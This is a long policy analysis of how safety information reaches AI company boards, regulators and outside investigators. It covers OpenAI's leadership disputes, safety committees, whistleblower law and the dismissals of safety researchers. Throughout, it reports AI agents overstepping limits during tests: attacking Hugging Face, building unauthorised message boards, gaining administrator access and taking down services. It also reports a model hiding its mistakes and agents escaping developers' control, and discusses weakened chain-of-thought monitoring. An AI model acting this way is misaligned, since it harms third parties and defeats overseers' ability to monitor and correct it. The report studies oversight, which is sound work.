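OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require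 his removal. Taylor and Summers later wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

Much of the review is compatible with what the former directors said, though people often treat it as a rebuttal. Toner denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the firing, and blamed a gradual loss of trust. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which leaves open whether Altman had given the board false information. The later board's experience of Altman is evidence of how he behaved in 2024, but he had just seen one board try to remove him for lack of candour, so he had good reason to be careful with the next.

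### What sworn testimony and the New Yorker added

The earlier accounts became harder to dismiss when witnesses gave them under oath in the 2026 trial. McCauley said that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit meaningfully oversaw the business. Toner testified that she was not surprised to have heard nothing about ChatGPT in advance because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board with oversight, according to a court log by Verge reporter Lopatto.

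Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility throughout. When one of them said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk owns a rival AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, so his lawyers had good reason to pick the most damaging episodes. Campbell confirmed the skipped review in India, but she also agreed under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's company did.

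A month before the trial testimony, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based partly on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos and notes as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

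Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes mainly record what the two men believed. The memos show that executives were making such complaints before the firing, so the former directors did not invent them afterwards to justify themselves. Amodei's notes are less informative about this dispute because he left OpenAI in 2020 (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*), so he can't have recorded what the board heard about ChatGPT or GPT-4. Both men now run competitors to OpenAI.

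On present evidence, directors were almost certainly not told about ChatGPT's launch beforehand, and executives probably gave them an incomplete picture of some safety reviews. It is much harder to establish from outside whether Altman meant to deceive them.

### A committee to hear about safety

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman led it at first, as Peters reported for The Verge, so he helped lead the directors' scrutiny of his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it could delay a launch until its concerns were addressed, according to The Verge.

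The committee gained the power to stop a release, but it still relied on executives to brief it. The arrangement also centred on releases, so an incident during a test of an unreleased model, such as the attack on Hugging Face, might have come up in a briefing months later or not at all.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Their conditions cover its oversight of model development as well as deployment. The coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed the conditions in September 2026. Those most relevant to the flow of information are:

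| Condition | What is public |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, directors of the business consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter, but OpenAI has published no account of how directors apply it |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve the business's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract |
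| The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board and can observe meetings of the business's board | Kolter holds the post |
| The business gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs, free of charge | OpenAI has not published the agreement |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the foundation's board | The coalition found none, but Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to satisfy this |
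| Leaders of both bodies meet the attorney general's office regularly | The frequency and content of the meetings are secret |

The best evidence that the committee does something comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that "many other times" it had held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback. He was under oath and was the person most likely to know, but he also had an interest in the committee looking effective. He did not say publicly which models were involved or what had worried the committee.

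His informal delays may be the more encouraging detail, because a committee that refuses to finish its review until it gets more data gives executives who want to launch a reason to provide it. The tactic works only when executives need the committee's approval, and no one needs its approval to keep quiet about an alert during a test.

None of the conditions, as the coalition lists them, sets a deadline for telling the committee about an incident. A deadline would be easy to add. The committee could also ask to receive serious alerts directly, or hire a few people who report only to it. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. They all work in the business, under the executives whom the committee oversees.

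Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's business and its foundation, seems to see this division as natural. Asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, he testified that the business "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The coalition objects that this leaves out the foundation's duty to oversee the business, though given the question, Taylor may not have meant to describe the foundation's whole role. Still, a committee can oversee 200 researchers without doing its own research, but it needs someone to read what they write.

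### What Anthropic sends to its board and Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out some of what executives must tell the board. Under the May 2025 version, if executives decided that a model could go ahead without stronger safeguards, they first had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the underlying report and any internal or external feedback. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and reports about the officer himself could go to directors.

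Requiring the feedback was a good idea because directors could then see whether anyone had disagreed. It is harder to pass off a selective summary as complete when the objections come with it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around its Risk Reports, some of which need approval from both the board and the Trust.

Both versions deal mainly with decisions about whether a model is safe enough. A break-in during a misconfigured test isn't clearly part of such a decision. Directors might hear about it if someone classified it as a breach of the policy.

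### What either board knew about the 2026 incidents

OpenAI staff had at least two chances to warn the board before the attack on Hugging Face. The first was the internal team's discovery in late May. The second was a monitoring alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

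No public record shows that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about either event at the time. The committee's first recorded involvement came on 24 July, when OpenAI said it was overseeing the company's review of the attack (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). That was 27 days after the alert and three days after OpenAI told the public. Directors may well have heard earlier in private.

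An on-call engineer would not normally phone a director about an alert, and nobody should expect a part-time committee to supervise individual tests. The more useful question is whether someone senior should have told the committee by early July, when agents had taken down an internal service and OpenAI was deciding whether to resume testing.

The public record on Anthropic is even more limited. It doesn't show when the board, the safety committee or the Trust learned of the models' break-ins during tests dating back to April.

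It is also unclear how much the OpenAI committee knows about disagreements within the review it is overseeing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees involved in the investigation, who then published a letter about their firings.

### The directors' duty to find out

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system, rather than wait for executives to bring them bad news. The duty comes from Chancellor William Allen's 1996 opinion in *In re Caremark*, a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors.

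Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Shareholders can win by showing either that directors made no attempt to set up any reporting system, or that they had one but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Carelessness isn't enough, and Allen called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

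For two decades, shareholders nearly always lost. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more serious. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no process requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes showed no sign that they had told the board, which had heard favourable information about food safety instead.

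Blue Bell answered that it complied with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient for a company whose only product was ice cream. It called food safety "mission critical" and said the board needed its own way of hearing about it. The court allowed the case to proceed, and the parties later settled.

In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and managers had no set procedure for telling directors about safety problems. Shareholders also alleged that the board had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court refused to dismiss the claims, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. Neither case produced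 a verdict against the directors.

These cases apply fairly well to AI companies. A company that builds frontier models and has warned that they could cause catastrophes would struggle to argue that the models' safety is not central to its business. Blue Bell's favourable briefings also resemble a summary for directors that covers only the 94% of runs without hidden mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees on safety, so a claim that their directors made no attempt at oversight would probably fail. Shareholders would have to argue instead that a committee without a procedure for hearing about incidents is not a real oversight system, or that directors ignored warnings they had received. If the June alert never reached OpenAI's committee, its members did not consciously ignore it. Not knowing about the alert would help their defense if they had set up a reasonable reporting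 system, but would otherwise count against them.

The closest precedent may be a 2022 case in which the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but according to the complaint, the full board had not discussed it for more than two years. The judge considered this poor oversight but not bad faith. He also stressed that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law. Courts are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegality than for misjudging a business risk, so new reporting laws for AI companies may make such claims easier to bring.

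Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so a near miss that cost the company nothing gives them little to claim. They generally need to have owned shares when the events occurred, which rules out people who first bought Anthropic's shares in its November listing and want to sue over the April breaches. They must also plead detailed facts before they can use the court's powers to obtain evidence. Until then, they rely mainly on requests for company records, which since a 2025 change in Delaware law have mostly covered minutes and other formal board papers. Those papers can show that directors never discussed a hazard, but to show that executives knew about it, shareholders need a leak, an investigation or the company's own admission.

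In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, too, must watch for red flags within their own areas and report them upwards. An officer who knew of a serious safety finding and kept it from the board in bad faith could therefore be liable even if the directors were not. The on-call staff who handled the June alert were probably too junior to count as officers.

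## Staff warnings, confidentiality rules and dismissals

An engineer too junior to count as an officer may be the only person who can tell the board that a report is incomplete. She can raise the problem internally with her manager, a hotline or a director, or externally with a regulator, an independent researcher or a reporter. The law protects her when she speaks to only some of these people, and they may not be the ones who best understand the problem.

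### Warnings about test monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times published this account on 29 September 2026, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries the full text.

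The workers said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Employees also told the newspaper that staff had spent months asking about monitoring and about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's reply did not contradict the emails. He said the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

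The Times saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly sent the warnings. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker, because it comes from unnamed workers. But the employees were worried about the right thing, since OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitoring on the July tests that led to the attack.

The two employees had already warned people with the power to act. Those people also wanted to meet a release date, and no public record shows whether they told the board.

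Outsiders who reported security flaws had similar trouble. The security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems and reported it to OpenAI in July. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT logs on a compromised device. He says the report stalled until he directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. A junior employee with a safety finding may not know whom to contact.

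### Non-disparagement agreements and the right to warn

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects a company's secrets, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. In 2024 OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to sign a lifelong one. He refused, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

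Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, later alleged in a court declaration that Sam Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of these agreements. Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. A researcher who warned that a model was dangerous could therefore have had no protection if her employer had broken no law.

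### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January, applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors and interns. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief, so the policy also protects people whose concerns turn out to be wrong.

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", such as unsafe model behaviour or gaps in the launch process. Employees can report either anonymously through an Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. The company says it can't use the system's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. But if only five people have seen the transcripts described in a report, their manager may be able to guess who made it.

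OpenAI has a firmer process for misconduct reports than for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days, and investigators gather documents and interview those involved. For a safety concern, compliance staff consult experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may then take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for it.

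This division makes some sense, because whether a model is safe enough to test is often a matter of judgement, which a compliance officer can't settle by interviewing witnesses. But the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring could have gone through the whole process and received the same answer, since the compliance team might have concluded that the right executives had already made the decision.

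How OpenAI classifies a report can also determine whether anyone investigates it. The policy lists failure to follow the *Preparedness Framework* as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did so on purpose, and would need an investigation to find out.

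OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any government body authorised to receive reports, without telling the company first. It names the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. It does not similarly permit staff to talk to reporters or independent researchers, and its examples of misconduct include media leaks, other unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using "non-approved communication channels".

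### A proposal to keep reasoning readable

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that the chain of thought offers a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that developers should preserve it. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of what outsiders know about the dismissals comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, including an article republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

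In the summer of 2026, some workers at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Such a model might be more capable, but its developer would have less reasoning to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included two dozen staff, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

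By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he showed it to colleagues and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

If so, Balesni had raised his concern with almost everyone an employee is supposed to tell. The account doesn't include the board member's name or what that person did next.

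Korbak was also dealing with Greenblatt through METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had put Korbak on the team working with METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was therefore both an outside investigator whom OpenAI had let in for one purpose and a campaigner on a subject that involved its most valuable secrets. An employee could easily have lost track of which conversations the company had approved.

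### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Security staff called in several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

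A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Journal broke the news on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Representative Greg Casar responded that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and that he would demand an explanation.

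On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety and advisory bodies. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models and to let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes their request for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

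OpenAI answered the next day. Its research leaders wrote that the inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They didn't say what the breach was. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

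### Where the accounts differ

| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They broke clear policies on accessing and handling it | They never gave any to outsiders, and OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled |
| Contact with outsiders | They acted outside company procedures | Their work allowed the contact, and board members and senior executives knew of it |
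| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason for the firings | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeated access, though she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Motive | The firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out | OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests |

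Korbak and Balesni probably broke a written rule. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, and its January policy listed the use of unapproved channels as misconduct. The researchers say in their letter that they acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Both claims could be true if many people at OpenAI used Signal for work and managers let them. In that case, outsiders would want to know whether OpenAI had fired anyone less outspoken for using Signal.

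The deleted messages make the rest harder to settle, because no one can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to want records of conversations about its agents, since Congress was asking about the attacks and California had opened an investigation. Deleting messages is also awkward for safety researchers who want companies to keep evidence.

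Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking any confidential information to The Information. The three researchers deny it too, and OpenAI doesn't accuse any of them in its public statements.

The dispute about Wang should be easier to resolve, because an email system normally records who opened what. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's mail for recruiting, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. She says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before the dismissals. If OpenAI didn't object to the access itself, it must object to how she used it, but she says she didn't share the email's contents.

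Balesni says OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The best evidence against this is that they had freely criticised the company before, and OpenAI fired neither of them for it. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. The inquiry began after a leak.

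General alarm about AI does a company much less harm than specific facts about its models. A regulator can't check an employee's claim that AI might kill everyone, but would know what to ask for if the employee explained that the next model will write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI could have tolerated general warnings and still punished employees who disclosed specifics. It would also have had an ordinary commercial reason to punish those disclosures, because the facts about a model's reasoning were closely tied to the model's design.

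OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing its evidence, including the privacy of the people it fired. It could still show it in confidence to the directors on its safety committee. Those directors received the researchers' letter, and they oversee the company's review of the Hugging Face attack, a review Korbak had worked on.

### What colleagues learned

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues now feared raising safety concerns and were "afraid to talk to third parties". His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in people believing it. The blogger thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or a normal reluctance to discuss a personnel dispute.

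Staff had been speaking much more openly a few weeks earlier. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about the technology, and researchers at several labs then gave their own warnings, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down". Workers also pressed executives directly to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

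OpenAI's staff also knew of earlier dismissals. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her warnings.

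In each case the company cited misconduct, the employee pointed to a warning they had given, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right. These cases don't prove a policy of retaliation, since people who raise concerns can also break rules. But even without proof, an employee who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a warning will get her fired may leave it to someone else.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that will affect how much staff can tell them. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. That helps assessors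 who already know whom to ask for, but an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have to identify herself to the company.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a reasonable safeguard against rumours, and the right to report a refusal gives it some force.

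Anthropic is more open by default, and has told its staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators unless it falls into an excluded category. Model architectures are excluded because the company thinks they are likely to leak. A researcher at Anthropic with Balesni's worry about hidden reasoning might therefore find the relevant details off limits too.

### What California protects

SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of SB 53. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk if the company has broken no law. For these employees, the law closes part of the gap in protection that the "Right to Warn" letter complained about.

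The institute finds the boundary of "covered employee" unclear. A researcher who tests whether a model hides its mistakes would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintains the payment system and comes across transcripts of those tests probably would not, unless she could point to a violation. The protections also apply only to people with employment contracts under Californian law, which would exclude a Google DeepMind researcher employed in London under English law.

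A covered employee must also believe in good faith that the company's activities present what the California Legislature calls a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A model that hides bugs in 6% of test runs might not meet that standard, even though the board would want to know about it.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing. Directors can therefore learn of safety findings even if executives choose not to brief them. The main text of OpenAI's January policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly disclosures, though the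 company may handle those duties under another procedure.

An urgent warning sent through this channel could take as long as three months to reach directors. If an employee had used it to report the agents' message board on 25 May, just after directors received a quarterly report, the next report might not have reached them until late August, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began.

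The law requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with directors, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes these as summaries. If companies adopt that reading, someone in management will again decide how alarming a warning sounds to directors.

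Developers can't stop covered employees from taking a qualifying concern to the authorities, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. They must also give employees a yearly written notice of their rights. If a worker sues under these provisions and wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

For an employee in California, the position is roughly this:

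| Whom she tells | Protection, if the subject qualifies | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Fix the problem or pass it on |
| The internal hotline | Yes, and she can stay anonymous | Review the concern and take it to leaders or directors |
| A director | Yes | Question executives and inspect company records |
| A regulator | Yes | Demand documents and go to court |
| An outside safety researcher | Generally none | Interpret the evidence and warn others |
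| A reporter | Generally none | Publish it |

A regulator may badly need such help. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

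No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An employee who knew what the company had left out could tell the attorney general which documents to request, and the law would protect a qualifying report.

### Telling a private safety group

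Balesni and Korbak's contacts with Greenblatt raised a different legal question. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said soon after the firings that Californian law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company. Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to an external safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock also said this didn't make the dismissals right and he would wait for more facts.

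The main argument for wider protection is that directors and regulators may need independent help to interpret a set of transcripts, and many of the people best able to give it work at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood. These experts could tell a researcher within a day whether she had found something dangerous or misread her own test.

But a private group has no duty to the public and no power to make a company hand over documents. People in the field also change jobs often, so a trade secret shared with a nonprofit might later reach a competitor. A law that let each employee choose a trusted outsider would be hard to limit to safety concerns. Companies might respond by showing sensitive results to fewer employees, which would leave fewer people able to notice an incomplete report to the board.

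European law offers a compromise: it keeps the company and the state as the normal recipients of reports, but may protect an employee who goes public when they fail. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, an employee who makes a breach of EU law public may be protected if she first reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also be protected if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

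California could adopt something similar for a short list of approved evaluators with secure systems and binding confidentiality duties. Except in an emergency, an employee would have to try the internal channel or a regulator first. The employee could share test results but not model designs. This would protect someone whose warnings about monitoring had gone unanswered. It probably would not have helped Balesni much, since he says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and shared no secrets. Because he and OpenAI disagree about what happened, a written record of what the company had allowed would have been more useful to him than a new legal right.

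### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category might well have covered the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

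The bill would protect disclosures to Congress, the Justice Department or the worker's own employer, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. A worker who faced retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. The bill wouldn't protect someone who took the same information to Redwood or a newspaper.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, names restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill and reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November.

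Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November's elections, but that it is still unclear what they will do about AI. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this bill passes before early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

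## What outside investigators are allowed to see

An AI company can invite an outside safety group to read test transcripts that an employee may lose her job for sending to the same group. The company decides what the investigators may read, for how long, and what they can tell everyone else. Each of these limits can lead an honest investigator, or her readers, to a wrong conclusion.

Suppose an outside evaluator comes to check the model that hid its mistakes in 30 of 500 test runs (6%).

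| Term of access | A possible restriction | The wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | She may test only released models | The company's models report their mistakes honestly |
| Period of data | She sees only runs from after the retraining | The problem never existed |
| Time on site | She has two days | She found nothing, so there was nothing to find |
| Staff | The company chooses whom she may question | Nobody inside was worried |
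| Samples | The company picks 50 transcripts for her | The rate is far below 6% |
| Redaction | The company cuts the worst transcripts from her report | The evidence is thin |
| Disclosure of redactions | She can't mention the cuts | The published evidence is all she had |
| Payment | The company pays her and may hire her again | Her mild wording means the problem is mild |

Who chooses the sample matters more than it may seem. If 30 of 500 transcripts are bad and an investigator picks 50 at random, she has about a 4% chance of missing all 30. If the company picks the 50, she can't calculate that chance, because it depends on how the company chose. Even an honest company can pick a misleading sample. For example, an engineer who searches the transcripts for the word "error" will miss the runs in which the model avoided the word.

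### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case is METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues described their terms in unusual detail, so readers can compare those terms with what came out later.

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. METR wanted outsiders to establish what the agents had done, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training had caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

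The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on the narrower kind, with two days on site and seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the behaviour. That was a fair question, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. But it is more comfortable for OpenAI if the fault lies with the test than with the model's training, and the investigators had agreed not to examine the training.

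They had also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in and OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model gained administrator access to the internal software service that later hosted the agents' message board, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' own data supported the end date, but checking whether agents had gained such access before 26 June was out of scope.

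Those dates excluded most of the German wiki activity, the visit to the Medicare portal, and the agents' targeting of two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May, which became public three weeks after the inquiry came out. A careful reader of the August report could have believed that the agents first went after Hugging Face in July.

The investigators filled some of this gap by interviewing nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. According to a footnote in the report, several of them said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

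### How more access changed the evidence

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but the sample could easily have overstated the share of agents that attacked. By the final count, about 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack.

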